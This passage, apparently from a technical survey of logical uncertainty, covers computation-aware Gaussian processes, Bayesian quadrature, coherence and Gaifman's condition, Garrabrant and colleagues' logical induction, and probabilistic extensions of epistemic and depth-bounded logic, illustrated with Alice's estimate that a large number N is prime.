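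The original methods were also slow. *Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* (2024), which uses the computational uncertainty to design stable controllers for robots with limited computing power, gives the time for i steps as proportional to N²i. Some ordinary approximations take time proportional to N. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) matched that rate by limiting which combinations of data the program may use and training it to choose informative ones. The new method can fit 1.8 million data points in a few hours on a single graphics processor, although the full table K would have over three trillion entries. Its accuracy is competitive with that of SVGP, a leading approximation, and it is less likely to treat real variation as noise. Users with large datasets can therefore include the uncertainty from unfinished computation without losing much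 speed.

### When the distribution is worth its cost

Alice could also have estimated her error by a classical method. The trapezoidal rule gives 0.340 with five gaps and 0.335 with ten. For a smooth function, halving the gaps divides the error by about four, so the remaining error is about a third of the difference between the two results, or 0.0017. For x² this estimate is exact before rounding, and subtracting it from 0.335 gives 1/3. It uses the same function values as the probabilistic method and is far more accurate than any of the standard deviations in the table. It would fail just as badly on sin²(10πx), because the trapezoidal rule would give 0 both times. For a single integral of a smooth function that takes little time to evaluate, there is little reason to prefer the probabilistic method.

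Whether Bayesian quadrature is worth the extra computation depends on how long each evaluation of the function takes. With 1,000 points, it generally needs about a billion arithmetic operations, which take roughly a second. If one evaluation takes a nanosecond, a classical rule could use a billion points in that second. If each evaluation is an hour-long simulation, the extra second is negligible, while each additional point in a classical method takes another hour. Briol and colleagues therefore concentrate on integrals where evaluating the function is the bottleneck, including one from a model of an oil reservoir. They also note that some combinations of points and priors reduce the extra work by several orders of magnitude.

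A stated error is also useful for deciding when to stop. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) suggests refining a grid until the variance falls below a tolerance. If Alice wanted a standard deviation below 0.001 and estimated the scale by maximum likelihood, she would stop at 49 points, although 13 are enough to bring the actual error below 0.001. The overcautious estimate would lead her to make 36 unnecessary evaluations. An overconfident solver would stop too early without warning, so anyone who uses this rule with a differential equation solver should first test the solver on problems with known answers.

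The original argument for probabilistic numerics concerned pipelines, in which one program's output feeds into another. For example, a program that estimates the parameters of a differential equation from data has to solve the equation many times. It could use a fast, crude solver and widen its intervals for the parameters to allow for the solver's error. Cockayne, Graham and colleagues point out that this works only if the solver is calibrated.

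Even calibration at each stage may not be enough, because errors can be correlated. The trapezoidal rule overestimates the integral of every function that curves upwards, as x² does. Suppose a program adds up the integrals of 10,000 slightly different functions of this kind, each with an error of about 0.0017 and a stated standard deviation of 0.011. The errors all have the same sign, so they add up to about 17. If the program treats them as independent, it calculates a standard deviation of only 1.1 for the total. The total is therefore off by about 16 standard deviations, even though each stated standard deviation was several times larger than the actual error. A joint prior over all the functions could account for the correlation, but it would require a much larger covariance table.

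## Probabilities for every mathematical statement

A prior over functions lets Alice bet on the value of an integral, but not on whether N is prime, or on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The most general approach to logical uncertainty covers all these questions by assigning a probability to every sentence of a formal language, usually one that includes Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), and revising these probabilities as proofs accumulate.

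The obvious target is a set of probabilities that respects logic completely. The logician Haim Gaifman made this precise in 1964. A probability assignment P is coherent if it meets two conditions:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a theorem.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true.

Coherent probabilities bring back logical omniscience. Only sentences that the axioms leave undecided can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which leaves no room for Alice's doubt about N. In 2012 Abram Demski therefore proposed a program that would keep revising its probability for each sentence, so that the probabilities converged to coherent ones. In *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues describe coherent probabilities as what a reasoner could reach after thinking forever.

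### Gaifman's condition

Coherence alone does not tie a general claim to its instances. Gaifman's condition does:

P(ψ(n) for every n) = the limit, as m grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(m)).

This requirement is natural because, if the only objects under discussion are 0, 1, 2 and so on, a claim about all of them is true exactly when every instance of it is true. The requirement also captures a kind of learning from examples, since someone who had confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number should be certain of it.

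Combined with coherence, though, Gaifman's condition removes all uncertainty about arithmetic. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. Each instance can then be proved by calculation, such as 8 = 3 + 5, so each has probability 1, and so does any finite number of them together. Gaifman's condition then gives the conjecture itself probability 1, even if the axioms do not prove it. If the conjecture is false, a calculation proves that some instance fails, so the conjecture has probability 0.

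The same happens with the twin prime conjecture, that for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. If there is a pair above n, a calculation proves it. If there is none, the argument about Goldbach's conjecture gives the claim "no pair above n" probability 1. Every instance of the conjecture therefore has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and by Gaifman's condition so does the conjecture. The same reasoning applies to statements with longer chains of "for every" and "there is". Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, use it to prove that the only coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic that satisfies Gaifman's condition gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

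They then use Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Every sentence has a code number, so a formula about numbers can describe sentences. Suppose some formula picked out exactly the sentences with probability 1. Gödel's technique of self-reference would then produce a sentence L equivalent to "L does not have probability 1". But having probability 1 now coincides with being true, so L would be true if and only if it was not true. No such formula can exist, so the probabilities are not definable in arithmetic and therefore not computable. Demski's strategy fails here too, because a program whose estimates converged to these probabilities would define them in arithmetic.

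Mercier and colleagues use this result against a framework for scientific reasoning that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. The framework adds empirical terms, such as "swan" and "white", to the language of arithmetic, and assumes that the individuals in every possible world are exactly the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Mercier and colleagues show that this assumption already implies Gaifman's condition, so the framework can't drop the condition while keeping the assumption. Gaifman and Snir knew about the difficulty and required only that the probabilities of the simplest empirical sentences be definable, since these determine all the rest. Mercier and colleagues reply that this weaker requirement defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language.

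Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no program can converge to probabilities that combine even a very weak form of coherence with two other requirements. The first is certainty about a universal claim given all its instances. The second is non-dogmatism, which forbids extreme probabilities for sentences that have no proof or disproof.

### Respecting only what the axioms prove

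A natural fallback is to drop Gaifman's condition and keep the two coherence conditions, which depend on proof and not on truth. Mercier and colleagues show that arithmetic can define probabilities of this kind. The construction starts with the theorems of Peano arithmetic and goes through all sentences in a fixed order. It adds each sentence unless the negation already follows from the collection, in which case it adds the negation. The finished collection is consistent and contains either the sentence or its negation in every case. Giving its members probability 1 and all other sentences 0 is coherent, and averaging several such assignments produces probabilities between 0 and 1.

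A program can converge to these probabilities by accepting each sentence provisionally and revising its choice when it finds a refutation, which happens only finitely often for any one sentence. But no program can compute them to a specified accuracy. If one could, a second program could go through the sentences in turn, keeping either the sentence or its negation so that everything kept so far had a positive joint probability. This would compute a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. Nor can a program produce lower bounds that converge to the probabilities, because subtracting a lower bound for "not φ" from 1 gives an upper bound for φ, and the two bounds together would give the probability of φ to any specified accuracy.

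Mercier and colleagues consider convergence alone almost worthless. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how fast the errors shrink. Here Alice could never tell whether the current estimate was close to its limit, or even whether it was too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues write that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". They do not discuss logical induction, which also sets conditions on the estimates before they converge.

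### Good estimates before the proof arrives

Convergence alone permits absurd behaviour. A program could give "N is prime" a probability of 0.99 until it tested N and found it composite, then switch to 0, and its probabilities would still be coherent in the limit. Two papers from 2016 proposed different ways to exclude this.

*Inductive Coherence* concerns relations between sentences. Suppose a fast program lists triples of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each triple is true, but the proofs of this get longer and longer. A program that assigns probabilities is inductively coherent only if the probabilities it gives the nth triple at stage n have a sum approaching 1 as n grows. Its probabilities must therefore reflect the pattern before the proofs are found. A modified version of Demski's algorithm achieves this. The algorithm draws programs at random, favouring short ones, treats their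 output as claims about which sentences are true, and keeps the claims that are consistent with those it has already kept.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) concentrated on frequencies in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*. They asked for the first digit of a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody is likely to ever compute that digit. But the number is a power of 3, and about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1, so 30.1% is a reasonable probability that this one does.

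Their algorithm finds such figures by looking for a reference class. This must be a set of sentences that a short program can recognise, and no other short program can pick out a subset in which the frequency of truth is clearly different. This condition makes precise which numbers count as "similar" to N. The class of all whole numbers fails, because a short program can pick out the even ones, and only one of those is prime. However, the algorithm is not designed to become coherent in the limit, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues left combining the two ideas as the next step.

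### Prices and traders

Logical induction combines them by means of a single requirement about betting. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in φ is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.63% for "N is prime" means that anyone may buy or sell a share for 0.63 cents. The set-up has three parts:

- A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day.
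- A deductive process is a program that publishes a finite and growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a program that decides on day n how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. An efficient trader does this in time polynomial in n.

On any given day a trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. Garrabrant and colleagues value these holdings in every world that the published theorems leave open. A world here is any way of marking sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many of these worlds are impossible, such as one in which a composite N is prime. If Tᵢ stands for the trades of day i, the trader's possible net worths are

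W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W still open on that day.

A trader exploits the market if these values are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This condition is weaker than the one in the classical Dutch book argument, which rules out any prices that a better-informed bookmaker could profit from.

Suppose a market always prices "the nth decimal of π is a 7" at 0.20, and Alice sells one share a day for 1,000 days. She receives 200 dollars. The first 1,000 decimals of π contain 95 sevens, so she pays out 95 and keeps 105. If the deductive process takes ten days to establish each digit, she has about ten unsettled shares at any time, and even in a world where all ten digits are sevens, she loses only 8 dollars on them. She exploits the market because her possible losses are limited while her profit grows by about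 100 dollars every 1,000 days. If the proofs took longer and longer, her unsettled shares and possible losses would grow, but she could wait for each result before selling the next share. She would still profit without limit, only more slowly.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, and the market prices φ at 0.20 and "not φ" at 0.30, ten shares of each together cost 5 dollars and are worth 10 dollars in every world.

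### How the algorithm finds its prices

A trader responds to the day's prices, so the market has to set prices that are safe however the trader responds. This is hardest for a sentence about its own price. Let χ be "today's price of χ is below 0.50". If the price is below 0.50, χ is true and buyers profit. Otherwise, χ is false and sellers profit. A trader who switched abruptly from buying below 0.50 to selling at 0.50 or above would therefore profit at any price.

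Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. For example, a trader who orders 10 × (0.7 − p) shares at price p does nothing at 0.70. Suppose a second trader orders 10 × (0.4 − p), and the market gives the first a weight of 1/2 and the second a weight of 1/4. The combined order is

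5 × (0.7 − p) + 2.5 × (0.4 − p),

which is zero at p = 0.60. If the combined order is to buy even at a price of 1, the market can safely charge 1, since no share is ever worth more. In the same way it can safely charge 0 if the order is always to sell.

With many sentences at once, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world, so its total gain can never exceed 1 dollar.

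The combined trader has to represent infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm takes more of them into account each day. For the kth trader on its list and every whole number b, the algorithm includes a version that stops before it can lose more than b dollars, and gives that version a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The weighted losses of all the versions never total more than 2 dollars.

Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. Its possible losses would be limited, so a version of it with a large enough budget would never have to stop. That version's gains would have no upper limit. Since the other versions can lose at most 2 dollars between them, the combined trader's gains would have no upper limit either. But the combined trader can't gain more than 1 dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

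### What follows from the criterion

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that if the stated property failed, some efficient trader would grow rich. For example, prices converge because if the price of φ kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent. If φ is a theorem and its price settled at 0.95, a trader could wait for the proof and from then on buy a share worth a dollar for 95 cents every day.

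Demski's algorithm already had both of these properties. The advance is that theorems can receive high probability before they are proved. If an efficient program can list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows, however hard the theorems are to prove.

Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though the axioms do not prove this in general. The sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but proving it means running the program, which may not finish until long after day n. A trader could profit repeatedly by buying a share whenever the price was below 0.95 and waiting for the run to finish before buying the next. The market must therefore come to price the nth sentence highly by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the rigorous mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks many of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved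 formulas and so learns to trust the next one. The prices for outputs 0, 1 and 2 must likewise come to add up to 1 by day n, even if nobody can predict which output will occur.

A sequence of sentences φₙ has no usable pattern, and is called pseudorandom with frequency p, if the share of true sentences is p in every subsequence that an efficient rule can select, including rules that consult the market's prices. For such a sequence, the market's price Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p.

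Garrabrant and colleagues use the decimal of π in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) already has too many digits to write out. If nobody can predict these decimals efficiently, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10. The nth decimal would not work as an example, because a computer can calculate it in time polynomial in n. An efficient trader could do so on day n and exploit even a price of 0.10, so a logical inductor's prices for these sentences must approach 0 or 1.

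The same applies to Alice's estimate for N. Primality tests take polynomial time, so if a list has an n-digit number on day n, the prices must approach 0 or 1. The density of primes, which gave her 0.63%, matters only for numbers too long to test by the given day.

Logical inductors are also calibrated. Among sentences priced near 0.80, the share that turn out true approaches 0.80 if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where it does not converge. Sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one remote digit of π per group determines whether its sentences are all true or all false. The right price for every sentence is 0.50, but each group, when complete, makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the share that are true is usually far from 0.50.

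Another theorem establishes non-dogmatism, which means that the limiting price of φ lies strictly between 0 and 1 if the axioms neither prove nor refute φ. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy a share for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12.5 and so on, without ever spending more than a dollar in total. In the worlds where φ is true, the value of its shares would grow without bound.

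A logical inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own prices, and these become accurate over time. Its present price for a sentence approaches the price it expects to set later, which is the consistency that Icard requires of someone choosing what to compute. The self-trust theorem goes further and shows that the inductor defers to the prices it will reach after more computation. Roughly, today's price for φ, conditional on the price for φ on some later day being above 0.70, is at least about 0.70.

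### What logical induction gives up

The impossibility results concern probabilities that are fully coherent or that satisfy Gaifman's condition. A logical inductor's prices on a given day can be computable because they are not fully coherent. Its limiting prices are coherent, so no program can compute them. They belong to the class that Mercier and colleagues found for their weaker conditions. A program can approximate probabilities in this class ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close its approximations are.

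The limiting prices cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms do not prove it. Every instance then has a limiting price of 1, and so does every finite set of instances, but by non-dogmatism the limiting price of the conjecture itself is below 1. The remaining probability belongs to consistent worlds that contain extra, "non-standard" numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, one of which is a counterexample that no calculation will ever reach. The same happens with the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The price of "no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 for any computable function f, however fast it grows, but the price of consistency itself does not. This is a loss for anyone who takes "every number" to mean every ordinary number, but no algorithm could satisfy both Gaifman's condition and coherence.

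Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and that most of its good properties hold only asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds". They call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that the way it updates its beliefs is not very transparent, so someone who saw the price of a conjecture rise might not be able to tell why.

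The lack of convergence bounds is a serious limitation. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the nth price on day n stays within that margin, but the theorems give no bound on when that day comes. A logical inductor also remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. The criterion therefore permits any price for N on the day Alice looks it up, whether that is day 23 or day one million. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about convergence still applies to a single sentence on a particular day. Logical induction adds a guarantee that, over an endless sequence of related sentences, the prices become reasonable before the proofs arrive.

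This limits one application. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers programs that can read one another's source code and must decide whether to cooperate. While the search for a proof continues, a logical inductor would give such a program a changing probability that the other will cooperate. But a program that must make its decision on a particular day needs a probability it can rely on that day.

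The criterion also leaves open what to think about, because Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process, whatever order the process publishes its theorems in. A process that publishes theorems in order of proof length will reach the proof about N in turn, regardless of when Alice has to bet. She could use a process that deals with N first, but she has no reason under the criterion to prefer it.

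## Whether ignorance of logic comes in degrees

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every statement, whereas in epistemic logic an agent either knows a statement or does not. When Alice first sees N, she does not know whether it is prime. She still does not know after she has ruled out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as factors, or after N has passed five rounds of the primality test. But her probability that N is prime rises from 0.14% to 0.63% after the first step and to 87% after the second. Researchers in these programmes disagree about whether a theory of logical ignorance has to include those probabilities.

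### Knowledge about knowledge, and odds for a bet

Epistemic logicians can point to problems in which the main question is who knows what. Suppose Alice publishes the product of two large primes so that others can send her encrypted messages. Bob will send a secret only if he knows that Eve does not know the factors. A formula with one knowledge operator inside another expresses Bob's condition exactly, but a list of probabilities for mathematical statements cannot express it. In *Against All Odds*, van Benthem treats reasoning about other people's beliefs as central to the logical account of communication, though he is unhappy that the logics keep getting more complex.

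Another case is Byzantine agreement, a problem in distributed computing in which the working computers in a network must coordinate even though others have failed. Halpern and Pucella cite an analysis from 1989 in which each computer runs limited tests and knows only what follows from them. The designer wants a guarantee for the whole network, and a high probability that each machine acts correctly may not provide one. If each of 1,000 computers had an independent 99% chance of acting correctly, the chance that all of them did would be about 0.004%.

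The case for probability starts from decisions. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, call a number that expresses an agent's uncertainty a forecast, and they want forecasts that guide her well. A forecast can concern something already settled. They credit Émile Borel with the remark that someone can sensibly be uncertain about a coin that has landed but that she has not seen. Alice should use N only if her probability that it is prime exceeds 91%. She does not know that N is prime whether her probability is 0.63% or 96.3%, so she cannot base the decision on her lack of knowledge alone. A mathematician who must choose which of two unproved lemmas to rely on faces the same problem, since she knows neither.

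Belief might be defined as giving something a probability above some threshold, a proposal van Benthem traces to Locke and Hume. If the threshold is 99% and Alice has 10,000 numbers that have survived the four small divisions, she believes of each one that it is composite, because she gives that a probability of 99.37%. Yet she expects about 63 of them to be prime, and the chance that all 10,000 are composite is roughly 1 in 10^28. Her beliefs are therefore not closed under "and", although philosophers usually assume that an ideal agent's beliefs are.

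Hannes Leitgeb proposed counting only stable beliefs, those whose probability stays above the threshold given any new information consistent with them. By this standard Alice does not believe that N is composite, because a composite number can pass six rounds of the primality test, and if N did so, the probability that it is composite would fall to 3.7%. This is a good account of why high odds fall short of belief. But Leitgeb's construction begins with an ordinary probability space, in which "N is prime" has probability 0 or 1, so Alice's figure of 0.63% cannot come from it.

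### Probabilities in the repaired logics

Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo (1990) devised a language with formulas such as "the probability that n is prime is 1/3". Their models spread a total probability of 1 over the worlds that the agent considers possible, and Pr(φ) is the total for the worlds where φ is true. Probability can also be added to the awareness models and impossible-worlds models from epistemic logic. These two kinds of model are almost equally expressive without probability, but Halpern and Pucella prove that they differ in expressive power when it is added.

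Awareness models keep every law of probability. The awareness filter affects only what Alice knows. The worlds themselves are ordinary, so logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds and have the same probability. In the model with a single world, where N is prime, Pr(N is prime) = 1 even though Alice does not know that N is prime. If she bet according to that probability, she would stake any amount on a statement she does not know to be true.

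Halpern and Pucella see no problem here if Pr stands for an objective probability, since equivalent statements have the same chance of being true. The problem arises if Pr represents Alice's own view. She may not know that her probabilities for two equivalent sentences are equal, because she is unaware of the formula that expresses this, but she can never know that they differ, because they are in fact equal.

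Impossible worlds have the opposite effect. Suppose Alice considers two worlds possible. The first has probability 0.7, and in it "N is not prime" is true and "N is prime" is not. The second has probability 0.3, and the modeller may choose which of the two statements are true in it.

| True in the second world | Pr(N is prime) | Pr(N is not prime) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "N is prime" only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
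| both statements | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| neither statement | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In general, the sum of the two statements' probabilities is 1, plus the probability of the worlds where both are true, minus the probability of the worlds where neither is. The probabilities of the worlds always add up to 1.

Halpern and Pucella prove that the only law of probability that holds in every such model is that each value lies between 0 and 1. Requiring Alice to consider the actual world possible does not restore any other law, because the modeller can give that world a probability of 0. Whatever Alice knows has probability 1, because it is true in every world she considers possible. But she can even know that her probabilities for a statement and its negation do not add up to 1.

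They conclude that impossible worlds are the more natural way to extend limited reasoning to probability. That seems right as a description of what a confused person might think, but it offers very little guidance. In the table's second row, Alice would pay up to 1.30 dollars for a pair of tickets that is certain to pay exactly one dollar, since one ticket pays a dollar if N is prime and the other pays a dollar if it isn't. The model also gives no reason to prefer 0.63% to 40%.

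A modeller can recover many of the laws by choosing impossible worlds that obey more of the rules of logic. Halpern and Pucella's recipe for three numbers produced eight worlds, one for each combination of prime and composite. Each world obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", even if its arithmetic is wrong, so probabilities spread over the eight worlds obey the usual laws for those connectives. If each number independently has a 0.63% chance of being prime, the chance that at least one is prime is 1.9%. When a calculation shows that the first is composite, Alice drops the four worlds where it is prime and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which lowers the chance to 1.3%.

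This works well as long as "prime" is only a label. But the claim that N has no factors can also be written as a very long propositional formula that describes a multiplication circuit and rules out every pair of inputs that would produce N. If N is prime, that formula is a tautology. It is true in every world where the connectives have their usual meaning, so its probability is 1 before Alice has done any work.

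### An algorithm's answer as evidence

In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) keep the definition that an agent knows whatever her algorithm answers "Yes" to, but they allow algorithms that make random choices and are sometimes wrong. Such an algorithm may answer "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next, so they first have to decide when "Alice knows φ" is true.

One might give a sentence a probability in place of a truth value, but Hosni and Landes show why no general formula can compute the probability of a conjunction from the probabilities of its parts alone. Suppose φ and not-φ each have probability 1/2. Such a formula would have to give "φ and φ" the same probability as "φ and not-φ", but the first must be 1/2 and the second 0. Halpern and Pucella avoid this problem by giving a randomized algorithm a complete sequence of coin tosses in advance. Each sequence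 fixes the algorithm's answer, so the probability that it answers "Yes" is the total probability of the sequences that produce that answer.

This is already enough for some problems in security. Let Eve guess r keys at random, out of T possible keys, when the messages she has intercepted use k of them. If she cannot already be sure of extracting a particular message, and k is less than half of T, her chance of doing so is below

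1 − e^(−2rk/T).

If 1,000 of 2^128 possible keys are in use and an attacker makes a billion billion guesses, the chance of hitting one of those keys is less than one in 10^17. A designer can prove a bound on how likely the attacker is to find something out, which combines the two sides' concerns.

For algorithms that can be wrong, the question is what a "Yes" is worth. Call an algorithm (α, β)-reliable for φ if it answers "Yes" with probability at least α when φ is true and at most β when φ is false. Halpern and Pucella measure the weight of evidence that an answer lends to φ as

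Pr(answer if φ is true) / [Pr(answer if φ is true) + Pr(answer if φ is false)].

A "Yes" from an (α, β)-reliable algorithm therefore has a weight of at least α/(α + β). They apply this to a primality test that always passes primes and passes a composite at most half the time, so one "Yes" has a weight of at least 2/3. The bound of 1/4 used for Alice's Miller–Rabin test gives a weight of at least 4/5.

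The weight looks like a probability but does not depend on how likely N was to be prime beforehand. If Alice has a prior probability p and evidence of weight e, Bayes' theorem gives

ep / [ep + (1 − e)(1 − p)].

With e = 0.8 and p = 0.63%, the result is 2.5%. Strong evidence that N is prime has left N very probably composite.

Someone who has no prior can work backwards to find which priors would justify acting. Alice needs odds of 10 to 1 that N is prime before she uses it. This requires a prior of at least 0.97% after five passes, 0.24% after six, and about one in 420,000 after eleven. After eleven passes, people who disagree widely about the density of primes can therefore agree to use N.

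However, a model that includes evidence still needs impossible worlds. In an ordinary model, Alice is logically omniscient, so the evidence for the truth has full weight before she runs any test. Halpern and Pucella therefore add a world where N is prime and a set of worlds where it is composite. The composite worlds differ in how many of the numbers below N would reveal that N is composite, since Alice does not know this number either.

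A more serious limit is that the degrees come from the coin tosses. Suppose Alice divides N by every prime below a million and counts finding no divisor as a "Yes". Primes always get a "Yes", but so do composites without a small factor. So β is 1, and the guaranteed weight is 1/2, which favours neither prime nor composite. But the divisions still raise her estimate of the probability that N is prime from 0.63% to 3.6%. That increase depends on how common such composites are among numbers of N's size, which is information about the prior. Evidence of this kind measures what a random test adds to Alice's opinion, so she still needs another source for the opinion itself.

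### Laws that reach as far as inference

The rules of probability lead to omniscience because they rely on classical logic to determine what follows from what. But according to Hosni and Landes, the logician Jeff Paris showed that the usual betting argument for these rules does not require the underlying logic to be classical. One could therefore keep the form of the rules and use a weaker notion of "follows".

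Baldi, D'Agostino and Hosni (2020), in *Depth-Bounded Approximations of Probability*, take a similar approach using depth-bounded logic, where depth is the number of nested suppositions. An agent begins with a total belief of 1, spread over the information she has. She may then consider a yes-or-no question and divide her belief between the two answers. At depth k she can ask at most k questions in succession. Her belief in φ is the total on the branches from which φ follows without any further supposition. The total on the branches from which not-φ does not follow in this way gives an upper bound.

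In an example adapted from theirs, Alice considers the statement "11 or 13 divides N". She assigns a probability of 1/11 to 11 dividing N and 1/13 to 13 dividing N, and treats the two as independent.

| Questions Alice considers | Belief that 11 or 13 divides N | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| whether 11 divides N | 0.091 | 1 |
| whether 13 divides N | 0.077 | 1 |
| both | 0.161 | 0.161 |

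At depth 1 her belief depends on which question she chooses, so Baldi and colleagues report a range, from 0.077 to 0.091. At depth 2 the order of the questions no longer matters, and her belief equals the ordinary probability. Her beliefs in a statement and its negation may add up to less than 1 but never more, so she would not overpay for the pair of tickets.

The laws apply gradually as she reasons more deeply. If φ follows at depth k from everything she starts with, she must give it a belief of 1 once she reasons to depth k. If ψ follows from φ at depth k, then from some depth onward her belief in ψ is at least as high as her belief in φ, whichever questions she asks. *Depth-bounded Belief Functions* (Baldi and Hosni, 2020) describes the result as a series of ever tighter bounds and identifies the conditions under which the series leads to a probability function.

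Bruno de Finetti hoped to derive probability from non-numerical judgments that one statement is more likely than another. Van Benthem reports that de Finetti's axioms turned out to be too weak and that the conditions found later were rather complex. Such comparisons also require logical omniscience, since whatever follows from a statement must be judged at least as likely as the statement itself. *Logical Approximations of Qualitative Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2021) uses depth-bounded logic to approximate these comparisons too.

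The main practical attraction of the depth-bounded approach is speed. For ordinary probability, deciding whether any assignment satisfies a set of constraints, such as "φ is at least twice as likely as ψ", is NP-complete. Baldi and colleagues show that the depth-bounded version of this problem takes polynomial time under certain conditions, and *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) also proves tractability under restrictions it calls "rather palatable".

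For Alice, though, depth is the wrong measure, as it was for knowledge. If her starting information includes N's digits and a primality-testing circuit, she would have to give the right answer a belief of 1 at depth 0, which rules out her figure of 0.63%. She can keep that figure only by leaving out the circuit, but then nothing connects N's digits with whether N is prime. The approach again suits Eve better, because factoring requires suppositions.

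### What would settle the dispute

Epistemic logics can already include probabilities. In Halpern and Pucella's awareness models, Alice can assign a probability to Eve having read a message. Van Benthem describes a probabilistic version of dynamic-epistemic logic, the logic of how knowledge changes with new information. It distinguishes an agent's prior probabilities, her probabilities for what the process she is watching will produce, and the trust she places in an observation. These systems represent what agents learn from events, but not what they learn by calculating.

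A joint system would have to let Alice give "N is prime" a probability of 0.63% while she knows N and understands multiplication. It would also have to make her treat "N is prime" and "N is prime, and 1 + 1 = 2" alike, since she can see at once that they are equivalent. If it could do both for several agents who reason about one another, it would resolve most of the disagreement.

The difficulty, as with knowledge, is that easy steps add up. If the probabilities had to be equal across every easy step, the 0.63% would disappear. Unlike a simple yes or no, probabilities allow a compromise, such as a rule that lets two statements one step apart differ in probability by up to 0.001. Statements three steps apart could then differ by at most 0.003, but after 1,000 steps the rule would impose no restriction. Alice's probabilities would have to stay close across short proofs, but she could assign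 any probability to a result that takes thousands of steps to prove. However, a bettor who noticed a difference between two neighbouring statements could buy one, sell the other and make up to a tenth of a cent on every dollar.

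## What makes a limited reasoner rational

Anyone better at arithmetic than Alice can take money from her by selling her tickets on statements he has already refuted. Researchers disagree about whether such losses show that she reasons badly or only that she has not had time to finish calculating.

In 1950, Good gave a probability of 1/10 that the millionth digit of π is a 7. He could hardly have done better, because nobody calculated that many digits until 1973. A laptop can now do it in about a second, and the millionth decimal is a 1. Suppose Alice has such a laptop but does not use it, and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10. She holds the same opinion as Good, but it is less clear that she is being reasonable.

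### Omniscience as an ideal

The strictest standard requires certainty about every logical truth. Declan Smithies defends it in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015). He argues that the logical facts themselves justify beliefs about logic, rather than anyone's experience of working them out, so everyone has good reason to believe every theorem, even without having found the proof. The standard doesn't cover empirical facts, so Alice can be rational without knowing who won a match she has heard nothing about. Extended to arithmetic, it requires both Good and Alice to be certain that the digit is a 1.

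Both fall short of the ideal, but a defender can add that the defect is excusable and that Good had the better excuse. This fits how people treat slips in long calculations, which they forgive but still call mistakes. It also gives Alice a reason to keep thinking, since every truth she discovers brings her closer to the ideal.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, finds the standard too harsh. He imagines a student who has just learned to use truth tables and is checking the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. She grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. It seems wrong to call her irrational for being unsure before she fills in the last row. Robert Stalnaker, who examined omniscience as an idealisation in 1991, pointed out that deductively omniscient agents have no use for deductive reasoning. The ideal therefore describes someone who never faces the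 student's problem.

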